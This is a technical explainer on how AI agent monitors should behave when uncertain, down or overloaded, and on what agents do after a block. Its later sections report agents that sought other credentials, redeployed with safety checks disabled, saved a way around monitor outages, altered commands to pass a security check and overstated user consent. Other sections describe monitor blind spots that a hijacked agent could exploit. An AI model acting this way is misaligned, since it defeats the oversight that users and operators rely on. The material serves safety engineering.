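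The tradeoff was much worse in Wu and colleagues' tests on dangerous tasks and their safe twins. In one version of their system, a language model predicted what a command would do by reading it and the files it refers to. The approving model had to rely on that prediction, which left it uncertain. Only 4 of the 102 dangerous tasks ended in harm, but the system blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins. In another version, the approving model received the results of running the command in a disposable copy of the project. That version allowed harm in 8 dangerous tasks but blocked only one safe twin.

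Blocking on uncertain predictions prevented four more harmful outcomes but caused 62 more false blocks. Each task ran only once, so the difference of four may be due to chance. Even if it is not, these rates would mean about 77,000 extra false blocks for every extra harmful outcome prevented if one real task in 5,000 were dangerous. At $5 per false block, that would cost nearly $390,000. Getting the missing fact is clearly better here than either failure rule.

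Sistla and colleagues met the same problem with actions that Tether can't follow, such as background processes and database queries. A stricter version of their rules, which intercepts every such action, harmful or not, would affect another 36.3% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% of those in LinuxArena. A blanket rule to fail closed would make the monitor nearly useless for database work until it could interpret queries.

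### When the facts change before the action runs

A monitor can also become uncertain because something changed after the agent looked, as when a colleague saves new invoices in "old-exports" before the deletion runs. Other changes, such as a new note in an audit log, don't affect whether the action is safe. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared guards that respond differently to these changes, using 16 operations on a real database, such as deleting an unused file or granting someone a role.

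The bluntest guard blocks an action if anything in the system has changed. A version guard blocks it only if the record it affects has changed. A condition guard rechecks the facts that make the action safe, such as whether anything still refers to the file, and ignores all other changes. Each guard faced 1,600 harmless changes:

| Guard blocks if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Actions that ended in a safe result, all tests |
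|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The affected record has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A listed safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

All three guards prevented every unsafe write in the main tests, where 45.5% of writes were unsafe without a guard. The condition guard looks far better than the other two only because these tests used dangers that its conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues also tried five dangers outside those conditions, including an expired approval and another password change already in progress. The condition guard let all five through. The two blunter guards stopped three, because the danger had altered the affected record, but missed the other two, where the change was in a different table.

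The right guard therefore depends on how well the designer knows what must be true for an action to be safe. For "old-exports", one condition might be that nobody has added or opened a file since the check. If the designer can't confidently list the conditions and the action is irreversible, the version guard is the safer choice, provided the record doesn't change too often. In a busier simulation with 16 programs writing to the database at once, the version guard's false blocks rose from 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts as the share of harmless writes rose from 10% to 70%.

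The source of the version number also matters. When the guard relied on the number the agent supplied, 4.9% of decisions led to an unsafe write, because some models supplied a different number from the one they had read. These unsafe writes stopped when the surrounding software recorded the number itself.

### How false blocks accumulate

A false-block rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but false blocks add up over a long task just as misses do over repeated attempts. If the errors are independent and the monitor wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions, the chance of at least one false block in n reviewed actions is

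1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 0.4%, about 33% of tasks with 100 reviewed actions will meet at least one false block. Small differences in f matter a great deal:

| False-block rate per reviewed action | 10 actions | 100 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode, March 2026) | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 0.9% (Auto-review, if users were always right) | 9% | 60% | over 99% |
| 4.8% (Jev 1.14 with clearer rules) | 39% | 99% | over 99% |

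For 95% of tasks with 100 reviewed actions to run without a false block, a monitor would need a false-block rate of about 0.05% per action, an eighth of auto mode's rate.

Reviewing fewer actions also reduces how much useful work is blocked. In OpenAI's snapshot, the reviewer checked 7.2% of actions, and its 7 denials amounted to 0.07% of all actions. At that rate, about 7% of 100-action tasks would have at least one action denied, including justified denials. Skipping review is safe only to the extent that the sandbox contains the other 92.8%.

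In practice, errors aren't independent. A monitor that tends to block a certain kind of command will do so repeatedly in tasks that need it and leave other tasks alone. It therefore affects fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but blocks those tasks more often.

In Claude Code, a false block usually only forces the agent to retry, so it needn't ruin the task. Even if each false block cost $5, false blocks would add an average of $2 to a task with 100 reviewed actions. If every false block ended the session, as a block does in Copilot Studio, a third of these tasks would fail.

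Because harmful actions are rare, most blocks are mistakes, as Sistla and colleagues point out. Suppose one action in 5,000 is harmful, and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it correctly blocks 166 and wrongly blocks about 4,000, so only 4% of its blocks are correct. Blocking is still justified if a false block costs $5 and a harmful action costs $5,000, because then only 0.1% of blocks need to be correct. But a user who sees 24 mistakes for every correct block may reasonably conclude that the monitor doesn't work.

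A count of blocks is weak evidence of how much harm a monitor prevents. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, include a denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if a monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with about 26 reviewed actions would include a denial even if no agent attempted anything harmful.

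### Harm that failing closed cannot stop

Failing closed prevents harm only when the monitor returns no clear verdict. Suppose 1,000 harmful actions reach a monitor that times out on 1% of them and wrongly approves 17% of the rest. Failing closed blocks the ten actions that time out, but about 168 of the remaining 990 still run because the monitor approved them.

Anthropic's examination of auto mode's misses helps explain why so many harmful actions get a clear approval. In most of them, the monitor correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrites the project's shared history, which the user never agreed to. The monitor finds something that looks like consent and doesn't check whether it covers the whole action. Anthropic tried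 to fix this by rewriting the monitor's instructions, but the drawbacks of every rewrite it tried outweighed the benefits.

The failure rule would matter more if the monitor reported when it was unsure, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did for six harmful actions. Auto mode's original monitor could answer only yes or no, so an approval based on a mistake about consent looked the same as any other.

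Other harmful actions never reach the monitor. The rates that Ji and colleagues published imply 115 misses in their stress test. The monitor approved 64 of these actions, and the other 51, which were edits to project files, were never sent to it. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. No failure rule could have stopped those 51 actions, because the monitor was never asked to check them.

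*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, and any monitor can check only the routes that pass through the place where it is installed. For example, a monitor between the agent and its online tools won't see a program that the agent starts on its own machine. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its aims could use such a gap in Auto-review by acting inside the sandbox.

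A monitor may also see only part of an action. Beno cut 20 very long actions to their first 16 kilobytes, and ten models that had caught every rule violation in the full versions then caught only 65.2%. The missing text should count as missing evidence. If the software shortens an action without notifying the monitor, the monitor may approve the harmless beginning, and the failure rule never applies.

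Several incidents in 2026 show how large the losses can be:

- In April, Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reported that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Beno cites what appears to be the same incident, in which the agent also destroyed every backup.
- In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.
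- Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored in one place appear in another.
- An agent with access to a production server reportedly deleted the finished edit of a television season weeks before its release, as described in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The edit had taken months.

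News reports can't show how often agents cause such losses, because nobody reports the deletions that went well. They are more useful for estimating H, the loss from a harmful action. Months of editing by a television crew would cost far more than the $5,000 in the earlier examples, and perhaps more than the $100,000.

The same is true of some actions that a monitor caught. Anthropic says that auto mode stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs on the company's computing cluster, and from making deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of specialised chips.

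Failing closed would help with mistakes like these only if the monitor detected that it lacked a fact. In the July incident, the agent mistook the database it was working on for a test database. A monitor that relied on the same conversation might have made the same mistake and approved the deletion. If the monitor had been required to confirm which database the command would reach, and had returned "unknown" when it couldn't, failing closed would have saved the data. Protecting the 48,000 files likewise depended on finding out where the junctions led, which a deletion command doesn't show.

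## What happens when the monitor itself is down or overloaded?

If a monitor fails closed, the agent cannot do any work that needs review while the monitor is down. Suppose the agent and the monitor are each available 99.9% of the time and their outages are independent. Both are then available at the same time about 99.8% of the time (0.999 × 0.999). The monitor's 0.1% downtime alone blocks every action that needs review for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month.

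The monitor may depend on other services too, such as a network gateway, a login service and a store of policies. If a reviewed action needs n independent services with availabilities A₁ to Aₙ, the share of the time in which it can run is

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ.

With five services at 99.9% each, A is about 99.5%, and reviewed work stops for about 3.6 hours a month. The formula overstates the loss when outages coincide. If the same server runs both the agent and the monitor, one fault will often take down both, and the agent will have no actions to block while it is down.

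Failing open keeps the work going but leaves some actions unchecked. Suppose an engineer's agent sends 20,000 actions a month for review at a steady rate, and one in 5,000 is harmful. About 20 actions fall within the 43 minutes of downtime. Letting them run costs $20 on average if a harmful action costs $5,000, and $400 if it costs $100,000. Failing closed costs about $43 if the engineer, at $60 an hour, waits throughout. All 20 actions wait for the same repair, so the cost isn't $5 for each. Failing closed is therefore cheaper only at the larger loss, and only if the delay doesn't make the engineer miss a deadline.

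### Why outages differ from scattered false blocks

If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance that it blocks three given harmless actions in a row is 0.004³, or about one in 16 million. During an outage, a monitor that fails closed blocks all three. If one check in 1,000 fails at random, a single retry reduces the failures to one in a million, but no retry succeeds during an outage.

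An outage also affects every session at once. Suppose 500 agents are working when the monitor goes down, and their software counts missing verdicts as denials. A limit of three denials in a row, meant to catch one misbehaving agent, would trip in all 500 sessions within minutes.

Claude Code avoids part of this problem by not counting some missing verdicts toward its limits on blocks. But Anthropic does not specify whether those limits include failures of Claude Code's own monitor requests, for example when the monitor model is overloaded. This matters most for the limit of 20 total blocks, because that count lasts the whole session and resets only when it reaches the limit. If such failures counted, a few short outages in the morning could bring a session so close to the limit that one block in the afternoon would interrupt it.

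Missing server verdicts count toward their own limit, so a long server outage can still end every unattended run that keeps proposing actions. In an interactive session, the user can reset the count by sending another message.

OpenAI states that in Codex, any review that does not end in a denial resets the count of consecutive denials, but it does not say whether that includes a review that times out. Vaughan (2026), in *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts*, includes a diagram of an early version in which a timed-out review leads to "deny", but that describes what happens to the action, not to the count.

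A timeout should leave the count of consecutive denials unchanged. If timeouts counted as denials, a short outage would interrupt every session that requested three reviews during it. If they reset the count, an agent whose forbidden attempts alternated with timeouts would never reach Codex's limit of three denials in a row, though it would still reach the other limit of 10 denials in 50 reviews.

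Copilot Studio has no such limit. If the outside monitor goes down, the administrator's setting determines whether every action goes through or each request ends at its first action.

### Two checking services that stopped traffic

On 12 June 2025, many Google Cloud products failed around the world because a service called Service Control kept crashing. It checks whether each request is authorised and within the customer's quota, according to Google's incident report, which a customer reposted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). In May, Google had added a quota check that did not handle errors properly. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields entered the system, spread worldwide within seconds and crashed Service Control in every region.

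Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40 minutes. But in some larger regions, the restarting copies of Service Control all accessed the same database at once and overloaded it. One region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. The outage also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began.

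Google plans to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can keep serving requests when one check fails. Failing open is easy to defend for quotas, since the likely harm is that some customers use more than their share for an hour. It would be much harder to defend for authorisation, and Google does not specify whether the plan covers that. A monitor that combines several checks could be divided similarly, so that a check on how fast an agent uses its computing budget fails open while a check on deletions fails closed.

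Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 is a closer parallel, because the part that failed was a machine-learning classifier. Cloudflare carries and protects traffic for many websites. It uses the classifier to score each request for signs of a bot, and customers can block requests by their score. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a file that lists the classifier's features. A database change added duplicates to the file, which pushed it over the software's limit of 200 features.

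The newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed and returned errors for all traffic that depended on the classifier. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many people. In an agent monitor, the second kind of failure would be harder to detect, because a missing verdict would look like a real one.

Other Cloudflare services also lost their checks, with different results. Access, which controls logins to companies' internal applications, turned away most people who were not already signed in. That stopped a lot of work, but nobody whose login check failed got into an application. The email filter lost one source of information about senders and kept running with less accurate spam detection, which Cloudflare says had no critical effect on customers.

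A second outage on 5 December affected 28% of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves and lasted about 25 minutes. According to Cloudflare (2025), staff were protecting customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability when they turned off an internal testing tool with an emergency switch. They had never used the switch on that type of rule, and doing so exposed an old bug. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats this kind of urgent fix as a tradeoff between security and reliability.

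Cloudflare then changed its failure rules. In May 2026, it reported that its software now keeps using the last working configuration if it cannot read a new one, which it calls "fail stale". If no earlier version is available, the rule depends on the service. The bot classifier fails open, because Cloudflare considers a less protected website better than an unavailable one.

That judgement doesn't apply to every agent. A website that lets in bots for an hour will usually recover, but an agent can wipe a database in seconds. Delay also often matters less for an agent, whose task can wait an hour, than for a shop, whose customers may buy elsewhere if its website won't load.

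### When everyone asks for help at once

A monitor can be running and still be too slow to answer. Suppose it checks one action at a time and takes a second on average. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and checking times vary randomly, the share of requests that take longer than t seconds is

e^(−(1 − ρ)t),

where ρ is the share of the time that the monitor is busy. With a ten-second limit, 0.7% of requests time out when the monitor is busy half the time, and 37% do when it is busy 90% of the time. If every timeout leads to a retry and the monitor still works through the abandoned requests, the retries push the load above what it can handle. The queue then keeps growing.

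People who answer questions from machines can also be overloaded. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker for confirmation and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests created a backlog, causing delays that added to congestion.

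According to Waymo (2026), a filing to California's utilities regulator, the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the requests began to far exceed their usual number, and at about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic, so the total overstates the effect of slow confirmations.

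A car that stops in a traffic lane is not in a safe state. SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled vehicles, but that figure probably counts stops rather than vehicles, since only 829 cars were there.

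Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment, and that they worked in smaller power cuts. But a cautious rule can become dangerous when hundreds of cars need help at the same time.

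A monitor that refers doubtful actions to people can also be overloaded. Suppose a team of reviewers can answer 20 questions a minute and usually receives 10. If a shared fault raises that to 30, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 questions are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach a reviewer. Even if the fault then disappears, the team needs another half an hour to clear the backlog.

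Waymo now has an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark traffic signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars enough context to send fewer requests. An operator could similarly tell all its agents about an outage, so that they turn to work that needs no review instead of each sending questions.

Waiting agents can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to untangle if the system treats each car as independent. An agent that locks a database while it waits for approval may hold up ten others. Reviewers should then answer that agent first, even if its question arrived last.

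### Outages caused on purpose

In the earlier example, where a harmful action cost $5,000, a 43-minute outage cost $20 if the monitor failed open and $43 if it failed closed. Those figures assume that outages are accidental. Suppose an attacker causes a share q of them and gets one harmful action through each time. Failing open then costs an average of 20 + 5,000q dollars per outage, so failing closed is cheaper once q exceeds 0.46%, or about one outage in 200.

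But failing closed gives other attackers a reason to attack the monitor, such as extortionists or competitors who want the work to stop. A stoppage is usually less harmful than a bad action that went unchecked, because people notice a stoppage quickly and it ends when the monitor returns, while the action may be permanent and go unnoticed for months. The exception is an agent that defends a system, for instance by revoking stolen passwords, because an intruder gains a great deal by stopping it.

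Operators often can't tell at first whether an outage is accidental or deliberate, so they can't reliably follow the ideal rule of failing open only during accidental ones. When Cloudflare had an accidental outage in November, its engineers initially suspected an attack because the system kept recovering and failing again, and the company's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time. An attacker could just as easily make a deliberate outage look like a routine fault.

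Some tools fail open in a way that makes an attack easier. cdot65's *Circuit Breaker* documents a feature of a small open-source tool that scans agents' activity using an outside service, AIRS. After a set number of failures in a row (five in the sample settings), the tool stops contacting the service for a while and issues its own "allow" verdicts instead. Anyone who can cause that many failures in a row can therefore turn off the scanning temporarily, and the made-up verdicts may hide this from people who read the log later. Pausing requests to a failing service is sensible, but the tool could return "no verdict" during the pause and leave the decision to the failure rule.

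### Backups, old rules, retries and drills

A backup monitor makes it less likely that an attack or accident leaves the agent unmonitored. Two monitors that are each available 99.9% of the time would be down at the same time for less than three seconds a month if their outages were independent. If a tenth of each monitor's downtime came from causes that take down both, they would be down at the same time for more than four minutes a month.

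Backups that look separate can fail from the same cause. In October 2026, a Google data centre lost power even though it had backup generators and both an active and a standby controller to start them. Google Cloud reports that both controllers ran identical logic and detected voltage on a supply line whose breaker was open, so the generators did not take over and the batteries ran out.

If Claude Sonnet 5 is unavailable from a customer's provider, Claude Code usually uses the session's own model as the monitor instead. This keeps reviews going, but the agent and its monitor may have the same blind spots. A model from another company would differ more, but it could still depend on the same infrastructure. TechInformed reports that Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, was unavailable during Cloudflare's December outage, so a backup monitor that also relied on Cloudflare could have failed at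 the same time.

The backup also has to handle the full load and should be about as accurate as the main monitor. If the main monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and the backup misses 40%, an attacker has a good reason to take down the main one.

**Last known good rules** protect against bad updates, like those that set off the Google and November Cloudflare outages. A monitor that can't read today's policy could use yesterday's. But yesterday's policy lacks any ban added today, and it doesn't help if the model that applies it is down. Old settings can also start causing problems when something else changes. In July 2025, part of Google's network lost contact with its controllers and kept running in a fail-open state. According to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident*, which reposts Google's report, this had no visible effect until a change in the network's layout sent traffic along poor routes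 and caused congestion. Old rules should therefore have an expiry time, after which the monitor returns "no verdict".

**Bounded retries** can get an agent through a short fault without overloading the monitor. An agent that retries every five seconds during a ten-minute outage sends 120 requests. If it starts with a one-second wait and doubles the wait each time, it sends nine. The waits also need some randomness. Otherwise, a thousand agents that lost the monitor at the same moment would all retry together, as the restarting copies of Service Control did. Cloudflare had a milder version of this problem in November, when a backlog of logins and repeated attempts slowed its customer dashboard after the main fault ended.

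Retries don't help if the cause of the failure persists. Anthropic reports that in older versions of Claude Code, an expired login token made every monitor request fail, so auto mode denied every action it tried to check until the token was refreshed. Claude Code now refreshes the token and retries once. To an agent, the original fault would have looked like a monitor outage, even though the monitor was working for everyone else.

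**Rehearsing an outage** tests whether the failure rule works as written. Google's faulty code had never run before the day it crashed, and Cloudflare had never used its emergency switch on that type of rule. A developer can disconnect the monitor in a test environment, have an agent propose a harmless imitation of a forbidden action, and check that the action does not run and that the log records no verdict. The developer can repeat the test with a slow monitor, an unreadable reply and an expired login, since the software may handle each differently. Reconnecting many agents at once shows whether the monitor can handle the load when it comes back up.

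A small drill won't reveal every problem. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in earlier, smaller power cuts. A useful drill therefore has to include roughly as many agents and questions as a severe incident would.

Drills can also show whether staff can reach the tools they need to repair the monitor. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) reports that the company's security systems blocked staff from some of the tools they needed during both outages. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise access to 18 important services, and more than 200 staff took part in a drill in April 2026. A company that relies on an agent to fix its servers could lock itself out in the same way if the monitor runs on the broken server and must approve every repair command. Engineers need a way to make the repair by hand, with its own access controls and log. They should also close any temporary routes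 they open in a hurry, a point Krebs on Security (2025) raised about companies' improvised workarounds during the November outage.

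## What does an agent do after it is blocked?

An agent still has a task to finish after a monitor blocks one of its actions. Suppose the monitor blocks it from deleting the folder "old-exports". The agent might find a safer option, such as moving the folder to cheaper storage, which lowers the bill without destroying anything. It might stop and ask the user whether anyone needs the folder. Or it might get the same result another way, such as by deleting the files one at a time. False blocks do little harm if agents usually find a safer option or ask the user, but a block achieves nothing if the agent manages to delete the files anyway.

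### The message that comes with a denial

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code sends the agent the denial in place of the action's output. The denial includes the reason for the block and an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith, which means looking for a safer path without trying to get around the block. Codex also returns the reviewer's reason and an instruction against workarounds.

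The reason for the block helps the agent fix the problem. If the agent learns that the folder may hold the only copy of some invoices, it can look for a backup. Without the instruction, it might treat the denial as a technical fault and try another command with the same effect.

Anthropic says a false block sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent reconsiders and usually finds another path. A retry costs far less than the $5 of an engineer's time assumed earlier, but this lower figure applies only when the agent recovers without help. If a retry costs five cents and the agent recovers from half of its false blocks, while the user spends $5 of time on each of the others, a false block costs about $2.53 on average. For a $5,000 loss, blocking then becomes worthwhile when the probability of harm is about 0.05%, down from 0.1%, so better recovery strengthens the case for failing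 closed.

Sometimes the blocked action was already the safest way to do the job, and then only the user can resolve the false block. In OpenAI's Codex, the user can pick a recent denial from a list and approve one retry of that exact action. Codex still sends the retry to the reviewer, along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can deny the action again if policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

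### How often agents recover

Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, Codex continued after a denial and found an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. They don't give the number of cases or define "acceptable". The figure also combines correct and false denials, so the rate after false denials alone could be higher or lower.

Wu and colleagues describe two examples of recovery in detail. Caper, the version of their system that tries out each command before deciding whether to block it, gives the agent a reason for every block and an instruction to choose a safer alternative. In one example, a user asked the agent to deploy a project with a supplied tool. Caper blocked the command because the tool also overwrote a source file, so the agent copied the files to their destination itself. In the other, Caper blocked a database update that would also have dropped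 three tables. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the part of the update that the user wanted.

Across the 102 dangerous tasks described earlier, the agent safely completed 62 with Caper and 18 with no monitor. Caper blocked the harmful command in 86 of the tasks. At most 16 of the 62 safe completions came from the other tasks, so the agent safely completed between 46 and 62 of the 86 tasks after a block. That is a recovery rate of between 53% and 72%, which is consistent with OpenAI's "more than half".

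Recovery was weaker on the SABER benchmark, which covers a wider range of dangers. Caper cut the share of tasks that ended in harm from 19.7% to 6.7%, but safe completions also fell, from 57.4% to 48.6%. The agent declined or paused for the user in 19.1% of tasks, up from 9.1%. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper without its reasons, so it is unclear how much the reasons contributed to either result.

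### How the stated reason changes retries

Zheng and colleagues tested the wording of the message directly, using 1,839 blocked proposals from four small open models. In every case, something had changed since the agent last looked, and the action was no longer safe. Any retry was therefore a mistake. Each agent received four versions of the notice:

| What the notice told the agent | Retries, all four models | Llama-3.2-3B | Other three models |
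|---|---|---|---|
| The record's version had changed, with a possibly outdated copy of the data | 48.2% | 96.5% | 31% |
| The record's version had changed, with the current data | 26.6% | 86.7% | 5% |
| A safety condition had failed, with the current data | 5.2% | 13.3% | 2% |
| Which condition had failed, and its current value | 1.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |

The models differed widely in ways the overall figures don't show. Llama-3.2-3B retried nearly as often with current data as with old data, and stopped only when the notice described the change as a failed safety condition. For the other three models, the current data accounted for most of the drop in retries. A developer who doesn't know which kind of model will receive the message should include both the current data and the description of the failed safety condition.

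Naming the exact condition prevented retries in only a further 3.6% of cases, less than the five percentage points the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. The small benefit matters because a detailed reason also shows a hijacked agent what it would have to disguise. But an agent may need the detail to find a safe way to do its task. In Wu and colleagues' deployment example, the agent would have had difficulty avoiding the damage without knowing that the tool overwrote a source file.

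The experiment included no safe retries, so it can't show whether the stronger notices would discourage an agent from retrying a harmless action after a false block. Larger models may also respond differently. The notices' wording affected only how often the agents tried again, since the guard decided whether an action ran.

### When a block saves the task

Blocking can also help an agent finish its task correctly. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested this on a simulated airline's customer service agent. The booking software carried out any well-formed request, even if it broke the airline's rules. In 78% of the observed failures with GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, the final bookings were wrong although no tool had returned an error.

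Researchers added four gates, which are fixed rules that check the database before a change goes through. One rejects a cancellation unless the ticket qualifies for it. When a gate rejects a change, the agent receives the reason and can make a new plan. Over 50 tasks with five attempts each, the gates raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many attempts produced almost the same gain. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points.

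The gates probably helped because a forbidden cancellation ruins the task, whereas a blocked one leaves the agent a chance to do it properly. Most of GPT-4o-mini's gain came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. The reasons given with the rejections may also have helped, but there was no comparison with rejections that gave no reason, so their effect can't be separated from that of the blocks. The gates fail open if they crash, so the gain came from clear verdicts and is not evidence for blocking actions when the verdict is uncertain.

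Accuracy made a large difference. The cancellation gate, which was right in all 161 of its rejections, accounted for nearly all of the improvement, while the baggage gate was right in only 2 of 42. In a separate test with a simulated shop, whose software already enforced its own rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. That drop may be due to chance, but the researchers attribute most of it to a bug that made a gate reject corrected retries. An agent can recover from a false block with one retry only if the monitor accepts the corrected action. In one of the airline tasks, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts.

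### How often agents look for a way around

Anthropic describes a case in which an agent responded to a failed action by trying a much worse one. After Claude's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

The original upload failed for some reason other than a monitor blocking it, and the agent looked for a different way to share the report. Anthropic gives similar examples from its incident log. One agent began searching for other credentials after a login error, and another repeated a failed deployment with the safety check turned off. An agent may also try to work around a false block, so stopping a harmless action could lead to a harmful one.

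The cost of a false block should include that risk. Suppose one false block in 100 leads to a harmful workaround, and the monitor misses 17% of these. At $5,000 per harmful action, this adds $8.50 to the cost of every false block, which is more than the $5 of the engineer's time. At $100,000 per harmful action, it adds $170, and the lowest probability of harm that justifies blocking rises from 0.005% to about 0.17%. The one-in-100 rate is invented, but a developer could measure the real rate by blocking harmless actions at random in a test environment and recording what the agent does next.

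Anthropic's own monitoring suggests that workarounds are rare. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that during internal use Fable 5.1 got around restrictions, or tried to, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model). In some of these cases it overstated what the user had authorised. In fewer than 0.001% of completions, it planned to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic also reports a rate below 0.01% for Claude Opus 5, including attempts to get past safety classifiers or network restrictions.

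These rates are hard to apply to blocked agents, because most completions never meet a restriction. Suppose Fable 5.1 meets one in every 1,000 completions. If it attempted workarounds in 0.01% of all completions, it would have tried to get around one in ten of the restrictions it met. The true rate could be much lower, since Anthropic gives only an upper limit, or higher if its automated monitoring missed some cases. A rate per denial would be more useful for choosing a failure rule.

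OpenAI compared two of its models in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover misbehaviour in general, so they don't show how either model reacts to a block. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, so some of the apparent improvement could reflect undetected misbehaviour.

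### Why a timeout needs a different message

A vague message such as "action failed" could lead an agent to confuse a denial with a timeout. If it mistakes a timeout for a denial, it may give up on a harmless action or replace it with a riskier one. If it mistakes a denial for a timeout, it may keep trying, as the models in Zheng and colleagues' experiment often did when the notice mentioned only a version change.

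Telling the agent that a timeout doesn't prove danger isn't enough. According to Anthropic, during an outage of auto mode's monitor, a near-final version of Fable 5.1 prepared and saved a way around future outages. In another case, a faulty security check was blocking all of the model's version-control commands, and the model altered a routine command to get it past the check, but auto mode blocked the attempt. The model was right that the check was broken, but that doesn't give an agent permission to bypass it.

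For "old-exports", the two messages could read:

- **Denial:** "The monitor blocked this deletion because the folder may hold the only copy of some invoices. Do not remove the files by another method. Find an option that keeps them, or ask the user."
- **Timeout:** "The monitor did not answer, so the deletion has not run. This does not mean that it is unsafe. Wait five seconds and propose the same deletion again, up to three times. Do not use a route that avoids the monitor. If there is still no answer, do other work and tell the user."

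An "unknown" verdict needs a third message that names the missing fact, such as the folder's exact path, so the agent can supply it.

### What repeated denials reveal

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. It may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, or make an honest mistake about what an action affects. An attacker may have hijacked it with planted instructions. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic said in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. Any of these could lead to repeated denials, and so could a monitor that keeps making the same error. For example, when Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate repeatedly blocked an agent, the agent was probably acting correctly.

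Agents can also retry out of confusion. Given the same notice about a version change and the same outdated data, Llama-3.2-3B retried after 96.5% of blocks and Phi-4-mini after 21.8%. Better information brought both rates below 5%, which suggests that most of the retries came from confusion rather than an effort to get past the guard.

How an agent changes its attempts after a block is more informative than how many it makes. An agent that repeats the same command may not have understood the block message. One that narrows the command, for example by deleting only files that have a verified backup, is probably looking for a safer way to do the task. It is a stronger warning sign if the agent tries a new method with the same forbidden effect, or claims an approval the user never gave. Even these signs don't establish what the agent intended, since Fable 5.1 misstated users' wishes while trying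 to complete their tasks.

Suppose attackers have hijacked one session in 10,000, and half of those sessions reach three denials in a row. Suppose one ordinary session in 1,000 does too, because the monitor keeps misjudging a command that the task needs. Then only about 5% of the sessions with three straight denials are hijacked. Three denials are therefore weak evidence against any particular agent, but they can still justify a pause. If checking a session costs $5 and a hijacked agent would do $5,000 of damage, pausing the agent to check is worthwhile once the chance of a hijack exceeds about 0.1%.

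## How do people respond to frequent blocks?

Pausing an agent for review helps only if someone reads what the agent was trying to do. People who are interrupted constantly often stop reading. They approve requests by reflex, write exceptions far broader than the action under review, or switch the check off. A stricter rule can therefore prevent less harm than a looser one.

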